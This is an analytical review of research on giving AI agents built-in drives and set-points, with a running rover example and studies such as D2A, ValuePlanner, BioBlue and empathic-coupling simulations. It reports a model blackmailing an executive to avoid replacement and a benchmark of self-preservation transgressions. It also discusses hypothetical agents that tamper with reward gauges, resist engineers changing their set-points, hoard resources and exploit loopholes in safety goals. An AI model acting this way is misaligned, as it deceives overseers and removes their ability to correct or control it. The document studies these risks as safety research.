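These patterns resemble Psi's modulators because they change how the model pursues a goal. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, moderate anger increased blackmail. Extreme anger led the model to reveal the executive's secret to the whole company, losing its leverage.

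The desperation in the coding test isn't a drive, because it tracks progress on the task. A stronger candidate appeared in another session, when the same pattern became active as the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) and needed to be efficient. A token budget is the agent's own resource, like the rover's fuel. But the model was reacting to a number in its text, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting internal activity that stored the assistant's emotional state. The patterns mostly represent the emotion relevant to the next few words. The model can use earlier text to reconstruct how the character felt, but if the software deletes that text, nothing the researchers found would preserve the feeling.

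### D2A and its simulated desires

Designers can supply the missing state by storing needs outside the network. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) gave simulated people needs such as hunger, health and energy, along with emotions and relationships, so that they would adapt their daily plans. *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made needs the main source of activity. Its agent, D2A, has 11 desires whose satisfaction decays over time. At each step D2A evaluates its current state, proposes several activities and selects the one that best fits its desires, so nobody has to give it a task.

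D2A's desires meet all three tests. They persist through every activity, change with what the agent has done, and affect its choices from the start. If the rover worked this way, a falling certainty score would eventually lead the language model to propose exploring.

Wang and colleagues compared how human-like the activities of D2A and other language-model agents seemed in a text-based simulation of daily life. They report that D2A won between 66 and 85 per cent of the comparisons, although the caption of their figure, read literally, means that the other agents won them.

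Even if D2A won, the comparison doesn't show that the changing desires were responsible. The other agents never received the desire states, so D2A also had more information about what a person might want. Giving the other agents a fixed prompt to live like someone who gets hungry, tired and lonely might have removed much of D2A's advantage.

D2A's desires affect its behaviour by changing the text that the language model works from. In effect, the software writes a new prompt whenever a desire changes, so the difference between a drive and a prompt is also smaller here than it seems. The useful question is whether a changing prompt works better than a fixed one. The test suggested for Psi's modulators would work here too. It would compare an agent's own desire values with values recorded from another agent and with a fixed description.

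#### What judges of human-likeness reward

Adding a mechanism can make an agent seem more human-like for reasons unrelated to needs. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) describes eight simulated townspeople with separate modules for feelings, self-image and wandering thoughts. On a scale from 0 to 5, three evaluators gave the complete agent 4.57 for credibility and a version without the modules 4.21. The module for wandering thoughts raised behavioural diversity from 2.73 to 3.93. After a failed job interview, agents without it took a walk or talked to a friend, while an agent with it might visit an animal shelter. This more unusual choice adds variety, but it is no more typical of people than a walk.

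Varied behaviour over a long period doesn't require needs either. *E2SIM* (2026) simulates people with stable characteristics whose goals, plans and knowledge change as they interact. In a single 60-day run, they produced more storylines that an evaluator judged meaningful, and fewer near-repetitions, than four systems based on prompting. The simulation achieved this by updating goals, without any hunger or loneliness that built up over time.

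### Seven values in a household

In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider needs such as hunger too reactive to guide an agent's longer-term choices. Their household agent, ValuePlanner, has seven values adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values: physical security, a secure environment, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the home) and enrichment (making ordinary activities more satisfying).

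Each simulated personality has a fixed weight for every value, and the total value of its activities is the weighted sum of the gains, like Baldassarre and colleagues' sum for competing desires. Suppose cleaning the kitchen brings a stewardship gain of 5 and playing a game brings a pleasure gain of 7. An agent with weights of 0.9 for stewardship and 0.3 for pleasure gets 4.5 from cleaning and 2.1 from the game, so it cleans.

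A language model proposes a list of subgoals, and a second call to the model criticises the list and asks for improvements. A conventional planning program then works out the individual actions. If it can't find a plan, the language model revises the subgoal.

ValuePlanner's weights persist across activities and work without task training, but they never change, so they aren't drives. The agent's energy and fullness do change. In one demonstration, an agent that valued achievement slept first when exhausted and pursued achievement earlier when rested. ValuePlanner therefore still relies on bodily needs to decide when to act on a value.

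This experiment gave every agent the same descriptions of the values, unlike the D2A experiment. Zhang and colleagues ran ten scenarios, combining five personalities with two starting conditions. A language model scored the value gained and inferred each agent's priorities from its behaviour. In the table, an alignment of 1 means the inferred priorities matched the assigned ones exactly.

| Agent | Value gained | Alignment with assigned priorities | Types of action |
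|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (reasons one step at a time) | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion (revises after feedback) | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.50 |
| Plan-and-Solve (plans everything first) | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.60 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.10 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

D2A's lead over an ordinary planning prompt shrinks to 0.11 here, which is tiny compared with standard deviations of about 5. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between D2A's method and a prompt, although it measured value gained rather than human-likeness, and D2A used someone else's values.

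ValuePlanner's advantage over the other planners seems to come from its critic. Without the critic, its score fell to 12.42, close to theirs. Two rounds of criticism raised it to 14.61, and the main result used four. The critic's instructions were to increase the same weighted total that the evaluator later scored, so some improvement was likely. Revising the plan after each successful step didn't raise the score. A version that never revised its plan scored 18.30, though it failed to execute its plans slightly more often.

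ValuePlanner also matched its assigned priorities no better than ReAct. In a separate study, people who watched its behaviour could infer those priorities better than chance, so the priorities do affect what it does. But the experiment doesn't establish that ValuePlanner follows them more faithfully than a prompted agent. ValuePlanner may have gained more value partly because it did more kinds of things.

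### Needs for a conversation

Numbers outside the language model could do more than add to its prompt if they helped select the action. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, which Anna Mikeda and Ben Goertzel published in June 2026, specifies an agent of this kind. Its needs include competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, nurturing (caring for the user) and legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits). Each need i produces an urge:

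uᵢ = ωᵢ × φᵢ(tᵢ − nᵢ)

ω is the importance of the need, t is its target, n is its current level, and φ is a curve that can rise slowly at first and then steeply. Mikeda and Goertzel call n a deficit, but the equation makes sense only if n is a level, because otherwise a larger deficit would produce a smaller urge.

Suppose the target for nurturing is 0.8, ω is 1 and φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))). At a level of 0.7, the gap is 0.1 and the urge is 0.02. If the level drops to 0.2, the gap grows sixfold to 0.6, but the urge grows about 40-fold to 0.73. A severe need can therefore dominate several mild ones, which Clarion's proportional formula doesn't guarantee.

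The needs also set six modulators, which Mikeda and Goertzel adapted from MicroPsi.

| Modulator | What it controls | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | Pleasant or unpleasant tone of thought | Balance of pleasure and pain signals from the needs |
| Arousal | Speed and readiness to act | Sum of the urges |
| Dominance | Approach or avoidance | Expected reward and competence |
| Resolution level | Detail or speed | Overall urge minus urgency |
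| Focus | Resistance to changing goals | Strength and urgency of the main goal |
| Exteroception | Attention to the user or to internal reflection | Whether the needs call for outward or inward action |

#### One turn, step by step

Mikeda and Goertzel illustrate the ten-stage cycle with a meditation guide whose student begins a session in distress. They give no numbers, so the ones below are made up.

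1. *Perception.* The agent detects signs of distress and retrieves recent sessions.
2. *Need estimation.* The urges for nurturing, competence and affinity (rapport with the student) rise sharply. Legitimacy stays normal.
3. *Modulation.* Arousal, resolution and outward attention become high, while dominance and focus are moderate.
4. *Feeling.* The agent labels this combination "concern".
5. *Appraisal.* It classifies the situation as distress and an opening for emotional contact.
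6. *Candidates.* It considers empathising, guiding the student's breathing, asking how strong the distress is and staying silent, among other actions.
7. *Selection.* A fast method that serves the most urgent need gives empathising a preference of 0.6 and empathising followed by breathing 0.4. A slower method that weighs all the goals gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal influence, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent chooses to empathise and then guide the breathing.
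8. *Action.* Only now does the agent produce the words.
9. *Evaluation.* The student responds well, so the agent becomes more likely to choose this action in similar situations.
10. *Blending.* The agent moves its stored state part of the way towards the new one. If arousal was 0.3 and the new value is 0.9, moving a quarter of the way gives 0.45.

The slower method in the selection stage adds up a score for each goal. Mikeda and Goertzel intend strong objections, especially about safety, to work almost as a veto, but in their formula an objection reduces only the score of the goal it belongs to. To work as a veto, it would have to multiply the whole sum. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for nurturing, 0.3 for competence and 0.2 for legitimacy. An action that scores 0.9 on the first two goals and nothing on legitimacy totals 0.72, which beats the 0.61 total of a legitimate action that scores 0.5,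 0.6 and 0.9.

#### MetaMo and stability

The final stage belongs to MetaMo, an earlier framework that describes motivation as a combined state of goals and modulators. Two overriding goals regulate how fast this state changes. *Individuation* favours continuity and safety limits, and *transcendence* favours exploration and growth. MetaMo also requires that small differences don't snowball. If d(x, y) is the distance between two possible states and F is one complete update, then:

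d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c below 1

When c is 0.8 and ε is 0.01, a difference of 0.5 shrinks to at most 0.41 after one update, and its upper bound approaches 0.05 with further updates.

Moving only part of the way towards a new state doesn't guarantee this. If the proposed new states are twice as far apart as the old ones, moving a quarter of the way can still increase the distance by 25 per cent. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not yet connected their scoring rule to MetaMo's guarantee. The guarantee also covers only stability, and an agent can be stable even if its needs are badly chosen.

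Mikeda and Goertzel describe their work as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system. They report no experiments, so there are no results to compare with those for D2A and ValuePlanner. Their strongest argument for explicit needs is that engineers could trace an action to the urge behind it. They give the example of an agent that stays silent because silence best regulates its needs, not because a prompt recommends occasional silence.

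Observing one well-timed silence wouldn't be enough to tell these two agents apart. An experimenter could change the stored nurturing level while keeping the conversation and the prompt identical, then check whether the chosen action changed. Deleting the old conversation but keeping the stored needs would show whether those needs carry anything useful into the next session. For comparison, another agent should receive a one-line written summary of the same needs, since a note saying that the student was distressed yesterday might work just as well.

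## Do drives with set-points prevent runaway behaviour?

In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel want their agent to keep each need within a target band. They warn that if it tried to maximise nurturing instead, it would behave like "some pathological caretaker". Some researchers consider target bands a safety measure because they let an agent stop once a need is in range, whereas an agent that maximises something never has enough of it.

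If engineers gave the rover one point for every litre of fuel it stores, the thousandth litre would earn as much as the first. The rover would then fill its tank, build more tanks and empty depots that a second rover needs. If its reward instead peaked at a set-point of 80 litres, it would stop there, because any more fuel would lower the reward.

A second need gives the rover another reason to stop collecting fuel. Suppose it is 6 units short of fuel and 6 units short of water, and has time to collect 6 units in total. If every unit earns one point and fuel is slightly quicker to collect, the rover should collect only fuel. If the penalty is instead the sum of the squared deficits, collecting only fuel leaves a penalty of 0 + 36 = 36, while collecting 3 units of each leaves 9 + 9 = 18. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, recommends a similar rule for goals with no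 natural limit. For example, each further square kilometre the rover maps should earn less than the last.

However, a set-point limits only the reward for success. The penalty for a shortage keeps growing as the shortage gets worse, so a rover far below its set-point has a strong reason to act drastically. A rival could provoke this by draining the rover's tank.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that strict maximisers would also be less capable. An agent with several independent values can ignore many possible plans, whereas a strict maximiser has to judge a rapidly growing number of them by their effect on one utility. But a maximiser could use the same values as shortcuts to narrow its search, without treating them as ends in themselves.

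### The BioBlue tests

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models respect such limits over time. They gave four text-only tasks to two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt.

In the task with two needs, each need has a target of 100. At every step the model reads the current levels and replies with how much to consume for each need. Consumption raises the levels, and random events raise or lower them. Small deviations carry no penalty. The model can't lower a level, so when one is too high it has to consume nothing and wait.

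| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one need near its target | Mostly succeeded | Mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent needs near their targets | Pushed one need far too high, sometimes faster and faster | Pushed one need far too high |
| Divide ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns | Tended to neglect one goal | Tended to neglect one goal |
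| Harvest potatoes that regrow | Harvested too little, in a repeating pattern | Harvested too much |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates. They published annotated files that contain only the failed runs, and the numbering of the examples suggests that at least nine of GPT-4o mini's ten runs with two needs went wrong in some way. This isn't the rate of runaway consumption, because the files include milder faults, such as consuming only 0 or 7 units at a time. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the failures because they start at different steps and affect different needs. Counting the runaway runs would have avoided both problems.

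In the most extreme published example, GPT-4o mini kept the first need within about 10 units of its target while the second kept rising. From step 31, the model increased its consumption by five units almost every step, from 15 units to 325 by step 99. The run ended with the second need 10,978 units above its target. In another run, the model managed both needs well for 41 steps before it began to consume too much. Once a model began to overconsume, it usually did not recover.

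Copying of earlier actions explains the most extreme of these runs better than maximisation does, although the runs resemble runaway maximisation. The supply was unlimited, so a model maximising the second need could have requested a million units at once. GPT-4o mini increased its request by five each time, as if continuing a number sequence. A later version of *BioBlue* also proposes that models increasingly base their actions on the pattern of their recent ones, but leaves open why this happens only with several objectives. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, suggests showing the model only the current levels, which are enough to work out the right action. If the runaway consumption then stopped, copying would be its likely cause.

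BioBlue doesn't test built-in drives in the strict sense. The models learned about their needs from a prompt and from rewards printed as text, and no drive helped select their actions. When the rewards turned negative, the models carried on. The tests are good evidence that describing a set-point to a language model may not make the model keep to it, but much weaker evidence about agents whose software computes a drive and uses it to choose actions.

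Both models date from 2024. Pihlakas planned in June 2025 to repeat the tests on other models, but the February 2026 revision of the paper still covered only these two. Current models can complete much longer tasks, so they may no longer fail in this way.

Related tests suggest that results from two models don't generalise well. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), which simulates the choice between self-preservation and harming people, reports an average of 24.7 transgressions per run for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and none for Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. Pihlakas and colleagues also cite Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, including models that made a profit in most runs.

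### Learning agents on a grid

Pihlakas's 2024 study also covered reinforcement-learning agents, which moved around a 5-by-5 grid and had to find food and, in some versions, drink. In the versions with needs, the agents lost points for having too little or too much food or drink. The table compares DQN, a standard learning algorithm, with three other agents.

| Agent | Food without limit | One need | Two needs |
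|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.9 | −90.8 | −181.8 |
| DQN, trained for about a million steps | 19.9 | −90.7 to −91.6 | −182.1 to −184.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0 | −92.8 | −185.5 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.9 | 8.2 | 16.1 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini scored almost perfectly when more food was always better, but no better than random movement when they had to stop once they had enough. GPT-4o mini had only one trial per task. The scores also combine the penalties for too little and too much food, so they don't show whether the agents starved or overate.

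Dulberg and colleagues trained agents that kept four needs near their set-points, so the failure to moderate isn't inherent to set-points. Those agents were rewarded for reducing their drives, so they earned reward as soon as a need moved closer to its set-point. Pihlakas penalised agents for being out of range and also gave them points for eating, which may have made moderation harder to learn.

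### Seeking certainty

A rover that plans ahead has reason to seek more fuel even when its tank is full, because its depot might fail next month. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an uncertain AI would want to spend the universe's resources on tiny increases in its confidence. An AI with even one thing to defend until the end of time would have a similar reason to keep using resources.

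Suppose the rover loses 100 points if it runs dry, and the chance of that is 10 per cent. Each reserve depot it builds divides the remaining chance by ten. The first depot saves 9 points on average, the second 0.9 and the third 0.09. The savings never reach zero, so if there is no penalty for building depots, the rover never stops building them.

Designers could respond by penalising effort. If the rover loses 0.5 points for each depot it builds, it builds two and stops. Even if it lost 10,000 points for running dry, it would build only four. With the same 0.5-point penalty, a rover that earned one point per litre would keep building as long as each depot held more than half a litre. A set-point therefore helps a great deal when effort is penalised, provided the rover can't avoid the penalty, for instance by getting another machine to build the depots.

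Designers could also have the rover accept the first plan that gives it at least a 99 per cent chance of staying in range. It would then have no reason to aim for 99.9 per cent. But seizing every depot on the planet would also meet the threshold, so this rule permits extreme plans even though it doesn't favour them.

The objection applies only to agents with foresight. A rover that reacts just to its current deficit doesn't calculate its chance of running out of energy next month. But foresight also lets homeostatic agents act before a need arises, so giving it up would make them much less useful. It is also unclear how many agents would gather resources in this way. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) questions how much the formal results on power-seeking establish.

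### Changing the gauge instead of the tank

The rover's drive depends on a fuel gauge. If the rover jams the needle at 80 litres, its drive falls to zero even though the tank may be empty. This is *reward tampering*, in which an agent increases its reward by interfering with the mechanism that measures or computes it.

Whether the rover has a reason to tamper with its fuel gauge depends on how it evaluates plans. If it has learned to seek reward, it has a reason as soon as it discovers that tampering works. A rover that judges plans by how much fuel it predicts will actually be in its tank can foresee that a jammed gauge will leave it stranded. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues on similar grounds that an agent will avoid changing its utility function, because it judges the change by its current one.

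This protection has a drawback, because a rover that judges every change by its current set-point also has a reason to stop engineers from lowering that set-point. Omohundro's argument about preserving goals implies this.

A set-point affects how far an agent would tamper with its gauge more than whether tampering is attractive. A maximiser would push the reading as high as possible, whereas the rover needs a reading of only 80. But jamming the needle there takes less effort than driving to a depot, and a rover that plans ahead might then guard the jammed needle against repair.

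A further risk is that an agent with an unlimited task will find ways around its set-point. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) predicts that an added safety goal would probably conflict with an AI's main goal, and that the AI would find loopholes in the safety goal. For example, a rover with an unlimited reward for mapping might keep its tank at the 80-litre set-point and store extra fuel in a container that the gauge doesn't measure.

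These arguments are theoretical. The models in BioBlue could not alter the reports of their needs. Researchers could add an action that changes the displayed level of a need without changing the real one, then measure how often agents use it.

### Needs that can't all be met

Several needs restrain one another only if the agent can satisfy them together. Suppose the rover's designers want it to keep its engine below 60 degrees and at least 40 litres of water in its tank, and they tested these targets in a cold region. In a hot valley, cooling the engine uses so much water that the rover can meet only one of these targets, so it can never rest.

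The more needs an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one is out of range. If each need has an independent 99 per cent chance of being in range, ten needs are all in range about 90 per cent of the time, and a hundred needs about 37 per cent. One need that the agent can't satisfy may also crowd out the others, as happened with Dulberg and colleagues' single learner.

### Which remedies have been tested?

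A *tolerance band* removes the reason to correct small deviations. Both of BioBlue's set-point tasks had one, and the runaway consumption still occurred. But Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not run the same tasks without a band, so the band's effect is unknown.

Another test limited effort to ten units per step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gradually shifted its units towards the first goal, and from step 11 it gave that goal all ten. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. The limit kept the excess from growing faster than ten units per step, but it didn't produce balance. An explicit hint to balance the goals improved performance, although GPT-4o mini still finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

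Other remedies change how an agent ranks or selects its plans. Pihlakas describes a design that puts safety goals first, but only until they reach a threshold. Without the threshold, the rover would build another reserve depot before doing any mapping, however little the depot reduced its risk. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes soft maximisation, in which the agent favours better actions without always taking the best one, and works through the consequences in example situations. A soft maximiser may still choose an extreme plan most of the time if that plan scores far higher than the rest.

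A *penalty for side effects* would apply when the rover makes changes such as emptying a depot or building a fuel store, so it is the most direct answer to hoarding. Designers would have to decide which changes count, because even driving leaves tracks. Pihlakas lists side effects as a theme for future tests.

For language models, Pihlakas also proposes regular reminders, clearing the history after a failure and training on examples of stable behaviour, but has not reported results. Pihlakas and colleagues point to a more developed method from Lu and colleagues, who stabilised models' behaviour by keeping part of their internal activity within a fixed region. That region is a tolerance band inside the network, but Lu and colleagues used it to keep models in their assistant character, not to regulate needs.

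For needs as simple as BioBlue's, engineers could enforce the set-point in ordinary code. A filter that blocked consumption above the target would have taken effect at step 10 of the most extreme run, when the second need was already 10 units above its target and GPT-4o mini's next action was to consume 10 more. A similar filter on a rover's fuel tank would not stop the rover from hoarding fuel outside the tank.

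## Can care for people be built in as a drive?

A set-point can limit how much fuel the rover takes, but it gives the rover no reason to leave fuel for an astronaut who needs it more. Several researchers have proposed building in a drive that responds to people's needs. They start from different models: a mother's care for her baby, a fixed cost function, the emotions that mammals share, and the brain circuits behind human social instincts.

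### Hinton's AI mothers

The best-known proposal came from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". As Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, which are the instrumental tendencies that Omohundro described. He doubts that people can stay in charge by dominating such a system, and the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

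Hinton credits evolution with enabling a baby to control its mother. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he says that "a lot is built into the mother" to make this possible. Zhao (2025) reports Hinton's example, that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, and adds that Hinton had held this view for only a few months.

Hinton has since distinguished understanding people from caring about them. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, describes Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a much smarter one would realise that the point was to give people a better world. He thinks greater intelligence might make people safer if their well-being were the system's main concern, but says the main concern of current systems is whatever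 goal they are given.

Hinton's proposal describes the result that developers should aim for, not a mechanism that would produce it.

### LeCun's fixed costs

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had outlined a mechanism in 2022. In LeCun's design, a world model predicts the outcome of each possible plan and a cost module scores the prediction:

total cost = Σ u × fixed cost + Σ v × learned cost

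The agent picks the plan with the lowest total cost. Each fixed cost measures one kind of discomfort, such as low energy, and training can't alter it. The learned costs predict what the fixed costs will be later, much as acquired value builds on innate value in the Darwin robots. The weights u and v set the priorities among these costs. LeCun suggested several fixed costs, including one that would fall when the agent perceived joy in people nearby.

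According to a commentary on illuminem, LeCun replied to Hinton in 2025 by calling for "submission to humans" and "empathy" to be hard-wired into AI. LeCun treats these as guardrails, objectives that apply to every plan whatever the task, and compares them to animal instincts. Hinton expects submission to fail once machines are smarter than people.

The two guardrails can also conflict. If an injured astronaut orders the rover to drive on without them, submission favours leaving and empathy favours staying, so the designers have to decide in advance which takes priority. If they add the costs together, a valuable enough task could outweigh both.

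Fixing the formula also leaves the meaning of its inputs open. A penalty for hurting people depends on a perception system that recognises people and predicts what hurts them, and the rover has to learn to do both. If it learned either one wrongly, the cost module would compute the wrong penalty, even if nobody could alter the module itself.

### Mammalian values as a starting point

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) expect an AI to learn most of what people value by observing them. They informally divide human values into three ingredients: values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural development. Designers would build in a rough version of the mammalian values, and the AI would refine it with methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone values from what they do.

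A better starting point should reduce the number of examples the AI needs, and so the number of harmful mistakes it makes while learning. Sarma and Hay mention a household robot that cooks the family pet because it recognises the animal's nutritional value but not its place in the family. Suppose each sighting of someone stroking the cat is four times as likely if the family loves the cat as if it doesn't. A robot that starts out 50 per cent sure that the family loves the cat will be more than 95 per cent sure after three sightings. One that starts at 1 per cent needs six, and may cook the cat before then.

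Sarma and Hay also hope to reduce conflicts between cultures by looking at the reasons behind people's stated positions. For example, if one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and another wants Italian food for the noodles, a Thai restaurant may suit both.

Sarma and Hay describe the mammalian values both as part of the AI's model of people and as part of its own motivation, so it is less clear where the values belong. In a model of people, they are a first guess and not a drive. If they were the AI's own motives, the AI would have the anger and territoriality that Sarma and Hay list as well as the love and playfulness. Sarma and Hay also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should have no innate desire to protect itself, which is hard to reconcile with giving it a mammal's fears. Designers would have to choose which of the mammalian values to include,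 and care for others may not work on its own.

### How can a fixed circuit respond to someone else's distress?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has tried to work out how the brain produces social drives, partly so that engineers could give similar ones to future AI. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a mostly innate part that steers it, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. Suppose a hungry person thinks about eating an orange:

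1. The learning part produces the thought.
2. A large set of predictors, perhaps thousands, reads the thought. Each has learned to predict one signal in the innate part, such as a sweet taste, pain or crying.
3. The innate part receives these predictions as a list of scores, along with direct signals such as hunger. It doesn't have to interpret the thought itself.
4. Fixed circuits respond to the scores. They might start the flow of saliva, and they mark the thought as good or bad. A good thought persists and can lead to action, while a bad one gives way to another thought.
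5. When the person eats the orange, the tongue supplies the actual taste, which corrects the predictor for next time.

The innate part has no concept of an orange, but it can still respond to one because a predictor has learned that oranges taste sweet. The predictor needs the tongue's signal to learn this, because that signal indicates whether the food was actually sweet.

No sense organ detects another person's distress the way the tongue detects taste. If a friend burns a hand, the observer's own nerves receive no pain signal. Genes also cannot connect a circuit directly to the concept "my friend is in pain", because each brain forms that concept during life, in a different pattern of cells.

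In Byrnes's candidate solution, a predictor learns from the observer's own distress. People use some of the same concepts to think about their own pain and someone else's, so the thought of a friend's burn briefly activates the same predictor. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. A second predictor learns to signal that a thought is about a person, using crude innate detectors for cues such as faces and voices. A fixed circuit can then respond when the distress predictor is active, the thought is about a person, and nothing is wrong with the observer's own body.

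A rover that worked in this way might receive these signals:

| What the rover is thinking about | Distress predictor | Person predictor | Rover's own sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its engine is overheating | High | Low | Engine too hot |
| The astronaut's suit is overheating | Briefly high | High | Normal |
| The astronaut is eating lunch | Low | High | Normal |
| An actor is pretending to overheat | Briefly high | High | Normal |

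A built-in circuit could prompt the agent to help an astronaut whose suit is overheating, even if the circuit contains no concept of a suit. But it would respond the same way to an actor pretending to be in distress, unless the learning part of the agent had recognised the pretence.

In Byrnes's account, the same combination that makes a friend's distress feel bad can make an enemy's distress feel good. Engineers who copied the mechanism would therefore have to control whom the machine treats as a friend.

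Byrnes considers the problem unsolved, calls the account of social instincts a sketch, and presents the wider model of motivation as personal belief, not a consensus among neuroscientists. Even if the sketch is right about people, it doesn't yet give engineers a complete circuit to copy.

The distress predictor learns from the machine's own distress, so a machine that cares in this way must also have needs that can go unmet. This complicates safety, because those needs give it a reason to protect itself. They also limit which kinds of distress it can respond to, because a rover that has only ever suffered from heat and lack of fuel has no experience that resembles grief.

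Engineers might avoid this because, unlike evolution, they can inspect a network after it has learned its concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues located patterns for 171 emotions in a language model without giving the model any bodily needs. Engineers could look for a pattern that represents a user's distress and attach a fixed penalty to it. They would then have to keep later training from changing what the pattern indicates, as happened to the value signal in Rohde and Di Paolo's robots.

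### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Detecting someone's need doesn't give an agent a motive to meet it. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tested detection and motivation separately, using a simulation based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

One agent, the Possessor, controls the food, while the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each has an energy level that is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step. The Possessor can eat the food to restore its own energy or pass it on to restore the Partner's. The run ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

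The Possessor learns from the fall in its drive, as in other homeostatic reinforcement learning. In two of the four conditions, Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's drive to it:

D = D(Possessor) + w × D(Partner), with w = 0.5

| Condition | Possessor observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
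| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, needed or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low |

Both agents survived for long periods only when the Partner's drive counted toward the Possessor's reward. Observation alone didn't lead the Possessor to help, but it improved the timing of the help when the Possessor already had a reason to give it.

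An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If both agents are low, eating reduces the Possessor's combined drive by 2.94 and passing the food reduces it by half as much, so the Possessor eats first. Once it has eaten, passing still reduces the combined drive by 1.47, with a 10 per cent risk of raising it by 2.94, so it feeds the Partner. If w, the weight on the Partner's drive, were above 1, the Possessor would feed the Partner before itself. An AI that always put people first would need a weight above 1.

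Observation alone was almost certain to fail. A Possessor that counts only its own energy never gains by giving food away, as Yoshida and Man's own analysis suggested, so information about the Partner is no use to it.

They also tried a row of five positions, where the Possessor had to carry the food to the Partner, and an open field where both agents could move. The field was a better test because even a selfish agent might benefit from keeping a helper alive. Either agent could be injured at random, and it then couldn't move until the other fed it. Again, only agents with coupled drives learned to help. But the selfish incentive was weak, because the chance of injury was only 0.05 per cent per step, or about 5 per cent over 100 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counted for only 37 per cent of an immediate one. Selfish agents might learn to help if they needed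 help more often.

In these experiments, the Possessor had direct access to the Partner's state. The follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, made the Possessor infer that state from an "expression", a set of five numbers that changed with the Partner's energy. The Possessor learned to decode its own expressions, which it could do because it knew its own state, and then applied the same decoder to the Partner's. This is a simple version of the transfer from self to other in Byrnes's account. In the row of five positions, pairs with full empathy survived for an average of 2,812 steps with a trained decoder and 1,182 with an untrained one. Pairs whose Possessor could only observe lasted about 350.

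The decoder worked because both agents turned energy into expressions by the same fixed formula. An AI and a person share no such formula, and people can hide or fake what they feel. The simulation also labelled which expression belonged to the Partner and added the Partner's drive by hand, so it skipped the step that Byrnes finds hardest to explain. Each agent had only one need, no assigned task that competed with helping, and no way to change w.

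### How far does the comparison with parents go?

Parental care shows that an inborn drive can lead a capable creature to serve a helpless one. The drive may also extend beyond a parent's own young. Edge's *Caring Machines* suggests that people's concern for others' feelings probably grew out of the brain circuits for parental care. Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, looks to caregivers in general, including grandparents, baby-sitters and preschool teachers, as a guide to aligning AI.

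But parental care is often selective. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb within hours of its birth and then drives other lambs away. An AI that copied this would protect its own users and might harm everyone else on their behalf. Byrnes's account has the same weakness, because the circuit that produces compassion for friends can produce spite towards enemies.

Parental drives also respond to cues, which can misdirect care. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because the chick's open mouth and calls trigger feeding. Even when the cue is accurate, the response can be harmful. Crying brings most parents to their baby, but it can drive an exhausted parent to shake the baby. Some hamsters kill part of their litter. A species can survive such failures because each one affects a single family, whereas one failure in an AI with power over everyone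 could be irreversible.

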